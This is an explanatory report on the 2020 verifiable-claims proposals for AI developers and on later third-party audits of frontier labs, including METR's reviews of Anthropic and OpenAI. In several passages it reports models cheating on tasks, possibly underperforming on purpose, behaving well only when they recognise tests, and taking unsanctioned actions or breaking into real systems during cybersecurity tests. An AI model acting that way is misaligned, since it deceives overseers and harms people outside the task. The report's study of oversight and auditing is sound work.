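# The 2020 "verifiable claims" proposals for trustworthy AI development, and what became of them

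## The 2020 report and what it means to verify a claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (April 2020), proposes ten mechanisms to help the companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI) support their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy with evidence that outsiders can check. The report has 59 authors from 30 institutions. It defines a mechanism as any process, system or approach that generates evidence about a developer's behaviour, and groups the ten into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms.

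### Principles that outsiders could not check

Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that over 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethics principles. Their source, Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), counts at least 84 "public-private initiatives", not 84 developers. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) also found 84 documents and sorted them by issuer. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18, while most of the others came from universities, professional bodies, non-profits and international organisations. The number of AI developers that had made promises about their own conduct was therefore well below 80.

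Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents, but the issuers had very different ideas about what a developer should disclose. Their suggestions included source code, data use, known limitations and investments. Calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

The 2020 report was concerned with what happens after a company publishes ethics principles. The principles are not binding, and people outside the company can rarely see whether its engineers follow them. Haydn Belfield, one of its lead authors, told the Financial Times that "we wanted to know how to tell if these are really true", in an interview excerpted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) similarly noted that critics found the principles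 vague and saw little or no means of accountability in them. Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, where ethical principles have had more success, and listed four things that AI development lacks: common aims and fiduciary duties (legal duties to act in someone else's interest), a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and robust legal and professional accountability. The report's ten mechanisms mostly try to supply the methods and some of the accountability.

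Brundage and colleagues illustrated the gap with questions different people might ask. A user with sensitive documents wants to know how well a machine translation service protects them. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led a self-driving car into an accident. An academic wants to study large AI systems without industry's computing power. A developer wants to know whether its competitors follow best practices or cut corners.

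The developer's question probably has the widest consequences. If companies can't check on their rivals, each has a reason to suspect the others of skimping on safety and to skimp a little itself. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" calls this a "race to the bottom". States negotiating over weapons face the same problem, and it remains unsolved in AI. In a passage reposted by the forum user Akash, Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company building general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art), wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too, which would first require systems for checking that they had.

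### Who wrote it, and what their names stand for

The project began in earnest with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Thirty-five people from universities, industry laboratories and civil society organisations took part, and 14 of them were later among the report's 59 authors. Five people led the writing: Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang of McGill University and the Montreal AI institute Mila. Wang did part of the work while at OpenAI. Ten authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google. Most of the others worked at universities and policy institutes.

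Specialists drafted the parts on mechanisms they knew, and outside reviewers commented on particular portions. The original subject was trust in AI development as a whole, but as comments came in, the authors narrowed it to verifiable claims, to "stay in our lane", as they put it. After that, they used "trust" only to mean the confidence one party gains in another's claims because of the evidence for them.

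Everyone named on the title page of the 2020 report contributed substantive ideas or work, which for some included taking part in the workshop or in later discussions. Being listed implies endorsement of the whole report only for the five corresponding authors. For example, the list includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, but readers can't infer from this that he supported all ten recommendations.

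*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges gaps in who attended its workshop. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and none were trans or non-binary. People of colour were under-represented, especially women of colour, even though many had relevant expertise. The report also expresses a wish for more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, politics and religions.

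Brundage and colleagues chose mechanisms in which they had expertise and for which the workshop had found concrete next steps. They mentioned other mechanisms but made no recommendations about them. For instance, they described safe channels for employees who want to raise concerns as a key foundation for verifying claims, but did not recommend any action on them.

### What makes a claim verifiable

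The 2020 report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely it is to be true. "Falsifiable" means that some possible observation would count against the statement. "How likely" makes verification a matter of degree, because a claim can have weak or strong support. The report expresses only the hope that developers could offer more support for their claims than they typically did.

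The report's six examples of claims a developer might make show how much verification depends on wording. One of the more specific is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". The vaguest is a promise to act, broadly, in line with society's interests. It is hard to think of evidence that would convince a company it had broken that promise, so as worded it hardly meets the report's definition of a verifiable claim. The report describes this kind of vagueness as perhaps the most serious obstacle to verification. It prefers codes of conduct, which contain concrete standards of behaviour, to general codes of ethics, because outsiders can more easily detect a breach.

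Computer scientists often use "verification" in a much stricter sense. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some precisely stated property, given certain assumptions. In 2020, such proofs were still at an early stage for AI systems that learn from data. One property researchers had defined precisely was pointwise robustness, which means that no alteration of a specified kind to a particular input, such as one photograph of a stop sign, will change the system's answer. A proof for one photograph does not carry over to others. Real models were also usually too large for the available techniques, and many of the properties people care about have no mathematical definition.

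Formal methods were more useful for the conventional software around a model. Brundage and colleagues cited an analysis of YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images, that found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. Fixing such errors is worthwhile, but it is far from enough to show that a car relying on the program is safe. For a claim like that, they envisaged something closer to a safety inspection than a mathematical proof, in which an inspector weighs different kinds of evidence and reaches a conclusion that may be wrong.

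The aim was to make trust in AI developers "well-calibrated", so that confidence in a claim rises and falls with the evidence for it. A mechanism that exposed a false claim would serve this aim even if it reduced trust in the developer.

### The ten requests

Each mechanism came with one recommendation, and each recommendation named someone who should act.

| Mechanism | Who should act | What they should do |
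|---|---|---|
| **Institutional** | | |
| Third-party audit (an independent outside body assesses a developer, with access to non-public information) | A coalition of stakeholders | Create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits |
| Red team exercise (a structured search for flaws from an attacker's point of view) | Organisations developing AI | Run such exercises; share best practices and tools |
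| Bias and safety bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) | AI developers | Pilot them |
| Sharing of AI incidents (unexpected or undesired behaviour that causes or could cause harm) | AI developers | Share more information, including through collaborative channels |
| **Software** | | |
| Audit trail (a traceable log of how people designed, trained, tested and ran a system) | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
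| Interpretability (methods for understanding how a model produces its outputs) | Organisations developing AI; funding bodies | Support research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning (techniques that protect data and models during training and use) | AI developers | Develop, share and use tools, with measures of performance against common standards |
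| **Hardware** | | |
| Secure hardware | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips, or establish best practices for secure hardware |
| High-precision measurement of computing power | One or more AI laboratories | Estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail; report on wider adoption |
| Computing power for academia | Government funding bodies | Substantially increase funding |

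Most of these recommendations are modest. On audits, Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how audits might work and who might pay for them. A company that ran one small bounty programme would have met the request on bounties, and a laboratory that carefully added up the computing power behind one project would have met most of the request on measurement. They went a little further on red team exercises and privacy tools, which they wanted developers to use as well as study, and their request for academic computing power would require substantial government spending. But on the whole, a developer could do what they asked without making its claims much easier for outsiders to check. Showing that the recommendations worked therefore takes more than evidence that they were adopted.

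*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* contains no draft legislation, and it addresses only its request on academic computing power to governments by name. CSER's launch announcement, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, described the mechanisms as voluntary. The report nevertheless states in its conclusion that regulation will be required to ensure that developers provide evidence for important claims. OpenAI announced that it would be "looking to adopt several" of the mechanisms but did not name which.

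One argument for starting small is that trying mechanisms early exposes their specific shortcomings and leaves time to improve them. Flo, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, made this argument but also warned that the first version of a mechanism could become fixed, in which case it might be better to wait until the design is watertight. A pilot is easier to abandon than a statute, so this worry somewhat supports the report's caution.

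### Claims, arguments and evidence

The report uses the assurance case, an idea from safety engineering, to explain how a log file or a chip could support a statement as broad as "we built this system in accordance with our principles". An assurance case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a top-level claim about a system holds. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. In some industries, a regulator must be satisfied with the argument before it grants a safety certificate. Uber had already published a safety case for its self-driving cars in 2019.

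A common way to lay out an assurance case is the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, or CAE, which the aviation, nuclear and defence industries use widely. The safety engineering company Adelard developed it, and Heidy Khlaaf of Adelard was among the 2020 authors. It works roughly like this:

1. State the top-level claim so that an assessor can find it true or false. "Unit testing is complete" is one of the examples in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.
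2. Break the claim into subclaims, and break those down further until each is narrow enough for direct evidence to bear on it.
3. Write out the argument that connects each level to the one above. It can be deterministic (if the parts hold, the whole must hold), probabilistic or qualitative.
4. Attach the evidence. It may come from the design, the development process, earlier experience, tests or formal analysis.
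5. Mark as an assumption anything that the case asserts without support.

Someone independent then challenges the assurance case. Its reasoning is defeasible, so the conclusion stands only until someone produces a good enough reason against it. Much of the value of writing out the whole case is that a critic can point to the exact step that fails.

The 2020 report also lists five standard building blocks for arguments. Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, calculation derives one quantity from others, and evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to evidence.

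### A worked example

Brundage and colleagues listed the claim "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". They did not break it down, but they described enough tools to do so. For example, a developer might run a translation service for confidential documents under a protocol with four rules. Only the translation software may read a document. The developer may train new models on a document only if the customer has agreed. It must be impossible to recover a document from a trained model. The developer must delete every document after 30 days.

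The claim is worded as a promise about the future, but evidence exists only for the past and the present. The first step is therefore to restate it as a specific claim about the past: "From January to June, the service handled all customer documents according to version 3 of its protocol." An auditor can find that statement true or false, and it can be split into five subclaims.

1. *The protocol covers every place where customer documents go.* Backups and contractors' machines count too. A third-party auditor with access to confidential system plans can compare them with the protocol.

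2. *Only the translation software read the documents.* An audit trail can record every access. Hardware can add stronger evidence. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor in which code and data have protection even from the machine's owner, and remote attestation is a cryptographically signed report by which the hardware proves to a distant party what software it is running. A customer's computer could demand such a report before it sends anything. Google's Project Oak was an attempt to extend the idea to chains of machines: each document travels with a policy, and an enclave hands it on only after checking that the next enclave will obey that policy.

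3. *The company trained no model on documents whose owners had refused.* Training logs should show which data went into which model, though a log is no help with a training run that nobody logged. Here the measurement of computing power comes in. An auditor who finds that a company had much more computing power available than its reported projects used has a reason to ask what the rest was for.

4. *Nobody can recover a document from a trained model.* Differential privacy, a technique that adds a controlled amount of statistical noise, puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what comes out. A red team can try to extract documents, and a bounty can invite outsiders to try. Failed attempts are weaker evidence than a mathematical limit, because the next attacker may be better.

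5. *The company deleted every document after 30 days.* Deletion logs and an auditor's spot checks help, but it is difficult to prove that no copy survives anywhere. A record of openly reported incidents gives some reason to think that the company would own up to a lapse. As the authors conceded, it does not show that the company reported all of them.

A decomposition argument joins these subclaims. They cover all four rules and every place documents go, so if each holds, the service kept to its protocol. This assumes that the auditor is honest and competent, that nobody has tampered with the logs, and that the enclaves are secure, although researchers have broken some enclave designs. The original claim that the service will keep to its protocol needs a further argument about incentives, for which penalties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation are relevant evidence. Eight of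 the ten mechanisms play some part in this example. The other two are interpretability and computing power for academia. Interpretability would matter a great deal for a claim about fair lending decisions.

### What verification leaves open

The example works because the claim is narrow. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that a system's narrow properties are easier to verify than its general ones, but that people tend to care more about the general ones. A score on a particular safety test is easier to confirm than safety. Even a claim that has been proven can mean less than the public thinks it does. A developer might support the claim "user data is kept private" with differential privacy, and a customer might take this to mean that nobody can learn anything about them from the data. In its original form, differential privacy guarantees only that an observer cannot tell, beyond a set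 limit, whether a given person's record was in the dataset. If the dataset reveals that people in a certain job tend to have a certain illness, an observer can still infer that someone who does that job is more likely to have it.

A verifiable claim can still go unverified, because somebody has to want the evidence, pay for the work and understand the result. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" expresses doubt that consumers would press for verification, since people who say they value privacy often choose convenience. It also argues that putting the burden on consumers would be wrong.

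Even when somebody shows that a claim is false, there may be no consequences. Members of marginalised communities often suffer most of the harm from AI systems, and often lack the political power to resist a system even when they can prove their case. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* calls for regulation to address this. Its ten requests are modest, most noticeably in that none of them would give people harmed by an AI system a new form of redress.

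Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, welcomed the list but objected that it covers only one way to build trust. Shah wrote that in practice we trust people because we think they want to do what we want them to do, whether out of conviction or because of their incentives. The ten mechanisms mainly address whether a developer tells the truth. A company could give an exact and detailed description of its system for tracking dissidents, let auditors in and pass every check, and the system would be no less harmful.

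The report acknowledges that making verifiable claims is "part of, but not equivalent to" trustworthy development, and that a developer's values and its willingness to involve the people it affects also matter. It cites a well-known model by Mayer and colleagues in which trustworthiness rests on benevolence, integrity and ability. Audits and logs are good evidence of integrity and ability. Benevolence is harder to verify, and it is close to what Mittelstadt found missing when he compared AI developers with doctors, who owe a duty to their patients.

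Outsiders can examine some evidence of a company's aims. Brundage and colleagues mentioned companies that adopt a legal form with a public purpose, and a proposed "windfall clause" by which an AI company would commit in advance to donating much of any extremely large profits. Such commitments change what a company stands to gain, so they are evidence about what it will want to do, and a lawyer can check whether they are binding. But Brundage and colleagues discussed them only as background and made no recommendation about them.

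## Third-party auditing: what an auditor needs to see and can conclude

Much of the evidence behind a developer's claims is confidential, sometimes with good reason, because it can include trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone misuse a model. A company can also use these reasons to avoid scrutiny. The 2020 report proposed third-party audits, in which an auditor examines the confidential material and tells outsiders whether it supports the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues wanted audits to be a robust alternative to companies' self-assessments, although outsiders would still have to trust an auditor from outside the company.

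The 2020 authors treated an audit as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. They thought it could take at least four forms:

1. An independent body audits developers, with government backing to police and punish them.
2. The audit happens entirely within government, though several agencies take part.
3. A private expert organisation, or a group of them, audits the developer.
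4. The developer audits itself and publishes at least some of the results.

Self-auditing is the weakest of these, because the company decides what to publish. Much of the work that resembles auditing at frontier developers has come from private organisations, especially METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI in 2020 and co-wrote the report, although this doesn't show that the report led to METR's work.

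### How an audit works

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, described what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer would involve. Miles Brundage was by then at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and six of his co-authors on the 2020 report also contributed.

An audit needs a claim to check and a standard to check it against. The standard may be the company's own safety policy, a regulation or accepted industry practice. A suitable claim can be harder to find. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would prefer outside investigators to form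 hypotheses about the risk and then look for evidence, as scientists do. The 2020 report raised much the same difficulty about ethics principles. Six years later, companies' statements are longer and more technical, but many still rely on words like "low" and "unlikely".

The company and the auditor then agree on access, usually in a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, so the developer can influence what the auditor examines, when, and how much it may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists what an auditor may need, including model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. The access needed depends on the audit's scope and how much confidence it is meant to provide.

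Auditors run tests, read documents and question staff. For example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI answered the questions on an "assurance checklist" as well, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Someone who relies on a model's written reasoning needs to know, for instance, whether the company trained that reasoning to look harmless. Usually only the company can say, so the checklist is reliable only if OpenAI answered it honestly.

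The company usually sees a draft of the auditor's report before publication. Brundage and his co-authors wanted companies to be able to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions, but outsiders can find it hard to tell corrections from undue influence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report and further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents during the review. This is a reasonable way to reach an accurate result, but it is closer to peer review than to an inspection.

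The company may also have a right to remove confidential material from what the auditor publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes one compromise, in which the public gets a summary or redacted version and the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report.

Audit findings go out of date quickly because a company can change a model, or the software around it, within days of the auditor's last test. Brundage and his co-authors therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when any of those conditions no longer holds. Under their scheme, an auditor would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts of a system automatically.

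### Why access matters so much

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, is the best-known argument that auditors need more access than a chat window provides. It distinguishes several kinds of access, each of which supports different conclusions.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to the model and read its outputs | Showing that a failure exists, if the auditor happens to find it |
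| Grey-box | Some internal information too, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Full use of the model's internals, including the ability to train it further | Much stronger searches for failures, and tests of what the model can do without its safeguards |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the company built, tested and uses the model | Checking the company's process and its account of its own tests |

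Suppose a company claims that its model is incapable of helping a novice to make a dangerous pathogen. An auditor with black-box access asks for help in 5,000 different ways, and the model refuses every time. The auditor can conclude that none of those prompts worked, which is considerably weaker than the company's claim, because the model may be able to help but have been trained to refuse. An auditor with white-box access can train the model to stop refusing and ask again. If the answers are still poor, the claim has much better support. With outside-the-box access, the auditor can also find out whether the company removed relevant material from the training data, and whether the company's own testers found anything it has not disclosed.

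A company can give an auditor white-box access without handing over a copy of its model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the auditor can run its analyses through an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the company's machines, or can work on the company's premises. Secure hardware may eventually allow such arrangements with less trust on either side. These options weaken the objection that deep access would give away the company's most valuable property, although an auditor may still learn secrets that it could leak by accident.

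METR's experience supports the argument about outside-the-box access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to other non-public information. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that deeper access had allowed it to put a limit on the risk without caveats it had needed before. It also found periodic assessments of a whole company more useful than assessments of one model at a time. An audit that starts with a product launch would miss any harm caused inside a company by a model that never goes on sale.

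### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict but deserve very different amounts of confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. A higher level means the auditor had to take less on trust, but the company may still have done poorly.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. It might have to assume, for example, that the model it tested is the one customers use and that the company described its training correctly. The January 2026 paper that proposed AAL-1 called it the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Most outside assessments fell short of this level because they used only public information and publicly available products.

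AAL-2 requires auditors to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and his co-authors thought the most advanced developers should aim for it in the near term. If a company told an AAL-2 auditor that staff review every alert from a monitoring system, the auditor would presumably want to see the alerts and the reviews.

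At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception by the company serious enough to affect the findings. The paper concluded that neither level was yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, auditors need evidence that the company could not have forged, and some assurance that they have seen everything relevant, including any training runs missing from the logs. They must also get this without exposing the company's secrets. The paper called for research and early pilots, and suggested having AI systems summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read directly.

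The right level probably depends on who needs convincing. A business customer may be satisfied with AAL-1. A developer deciding whether to slow down because its competitors say they have would have much more reason to worry about being lied to. This was the "race to the bottom" problem in the 2020 report, and an audit that relies on the audited company's honesty does little to solve it.

Some caution about the scale is sensible because three of its authors worked at METR and two at Apollo Research, another evaluator, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they also know how limited their access was, and they rated the best existing practice at the lowest of the four levels, which did not make their employers look good.

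### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

A review from October 2026 shows what an auditor can learn from a company's confidential account of itself. It covered the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. Misalignment roughly means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

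The argument closely resembles an assurance case. Anthropic divided it into eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment did occur. Another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

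In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument using only the internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but without the underlying records they had little means of checking whether Anthropic had reported that evidence correctly.

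Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training (the training meant to give models the intended aims). A finding that depends on a model not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe becomes less reassuring as models improve. There would be more hope of the next model being safe too if the finding depended on the developer training its models well or reliably catching them misbehaving.

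The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher level of risk. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well when it knows it is being watched can pass many tests without showing how it behaves at other times.

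The confidential internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have come away with too favourable a view, which is good evidence for the 2020 report's basic reasoning. The reviewers could tell the public that the examples mattered, but readers could not judge the examples for themselves.

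Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication review, though they made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback. The review's critical tone suggests that the veto did little harm in this case. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews the company allows, and can't learn anything about the others from one published review.

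### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had changed the terms for future work by the time the October review appeared. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members work with company equipment, have space in the company's offices and can use its internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported.

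Anthropic's reasons were similar to those in the 2020 report. It wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. However, the announcement tied the decision to more recent events, namely Anthropic's September commitment to stronger outside assessment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

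OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms compare as follows.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The internal Risk Report | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee can | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor |
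| Can the company block publication? | Yes | No | No; assessors publish independently |
| What can the company redact? | Any part of the review | Any non-public information | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is common when researchers report security flaws, because the company needs time to fix them. Delay is more of a problem for other findings. If a conclusion about a model is accurate for only a few weeks, withholding it for that long may do nearly as much damage as suppressing it. Agreed scopes may also let an assessor see a great deal about one question and nothing about a more worrying, related one. With four assessors, OpenAI may be able to cover more questions, but somebody would still need to combine their findings.

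The first results from METR's deeper access to Anthropic came out on 5 November and concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

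*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but "less than two" would leave most people with a quite different impression from "1.97, and possibly more than two".

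Readers could not see most of the reasons for METR's overall view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on the redactions. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

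In October, METR saw relatively little and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but nothing was missing from the published text. In November, METR saw far more and Anthropic had no veto, but much of the best evidence stayed secret. An auditor who works among a company's staff has more secrets to protect than one who sees only the company's written argument, and many of the auditor's strongest reasons will be things the company would never publish. Deeper access made METR's conclusions better informed, but it also left the public more dependent on METR's judgement.

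The redactions are hard to reconcile with the standard Cotra set out in September, that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie but should be able to read the evidence and form their own opinion about the difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also let companies learn from one another's safety work and let outsiders judge how good an evaluator is. A second opinion would be valuable here, because METR acknowledged in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, though, because information about how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR's right to reveal the existence and importance of redactions is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't let readers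 assess the redacted evidence for themselves.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An accurate audit is of limited use if the company doesn't change what it does in response. The most systematic evidence on this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper, who led the paper on black-box access, with Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

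The researchers then checked whether companies had responded to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

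Companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the serious findings, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting whoever found it, would count as not having responded. The true response rate is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher. But when a fix is undocumented, outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it was made, and the company may not have said anything.

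Individual cases show that outside scrutiny can have effects this measure would miss. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models automating research was very low. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting subclaims weak. Better arguments in a report are useful, but they don't by themselves make a model safer.

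An outside finding can also prompt a company to investigate. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published in October alongside an independent report, examined what had gone wrong.

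Preparing for an outside audit can sometimes uncover problems before the auditor has found any. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one example. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and had found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

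Governments have done little to make up for companies' patchy responses. The Belfer Center researchers found some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluation with practice in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that it would benefit from similar formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. Without such procedures, a company can decide for itself whether to reply when an evaluator reports a serious flaw.

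## Third-party auditing: who pays, who requires it and who checks the auditors

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force on audits, because the field had no established techniques or best practices for auditing AI. Developers, civil society organisations and policymakers would decide which applications to audit first, how to handle trade secrets, and how to standardise audits while leaving room for the technology to change.

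"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" left open whether the audited companies, large firms in the industry or taxpayers should pay for third-party audits. It also pointed out that the lessons from an audit could benefit people in many countries. This is a good reason to want audits, but it also gives each possible payer a reason to wait for someone else to fund them.

### Who took up the task force's questions

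Much of the later work on these questions came from separate organisations. METR began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and Apollo Research followed in 2023. Both learned to evaluate frontier models mostly by doing it, under agreements with individual companies.

AVERI, the institute that proposed the four assurance levels, has a mission very similar to the task force's. Miles Brundage, the 2020 report's first author, left OpenAI in October 2024, co-founded AVERI in 2025 and launched it in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the 2020 report offers "clues to the vision" behind the institute, because it proposed third-party audits and connected them to the problem of AI arms races. This is unusually direct evidence that the report had an effect, although Brundage was acting on a recommendation he had helped write.

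Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. It plans to develop standards and tools and run some pilot audits, but not to run audits as a business. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do that.

AVERI is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and some of its staff helped write the Forum's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage considers AEF-1 a great start but only a "bronze standard". A gold standard would settle practical questions, such as when a company must tell auditors about its training processes and whether auditors should work on company laptops. Evaluators can write such a standard themselves, but they can't make a company accept it without somebody else's authority.

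### Regulatory markets

The 2020 report described one way to fund audits and connect them to government policy, which was a "regulatory market". Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, had proposed the idea that January, and both of them were also among the report's authors. They argued that governments move too slowly to regulate AI well and have too little money to invest in better methods. In 2017, for example, Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the total spending of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. Their solution was to attract private money and talent to the job of regulating. It works as follows:

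1. The government decides what outcome it wants. In banking, to take an example from Hadfield and Clark's later *Regulatory Markets* (2023), it could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit.
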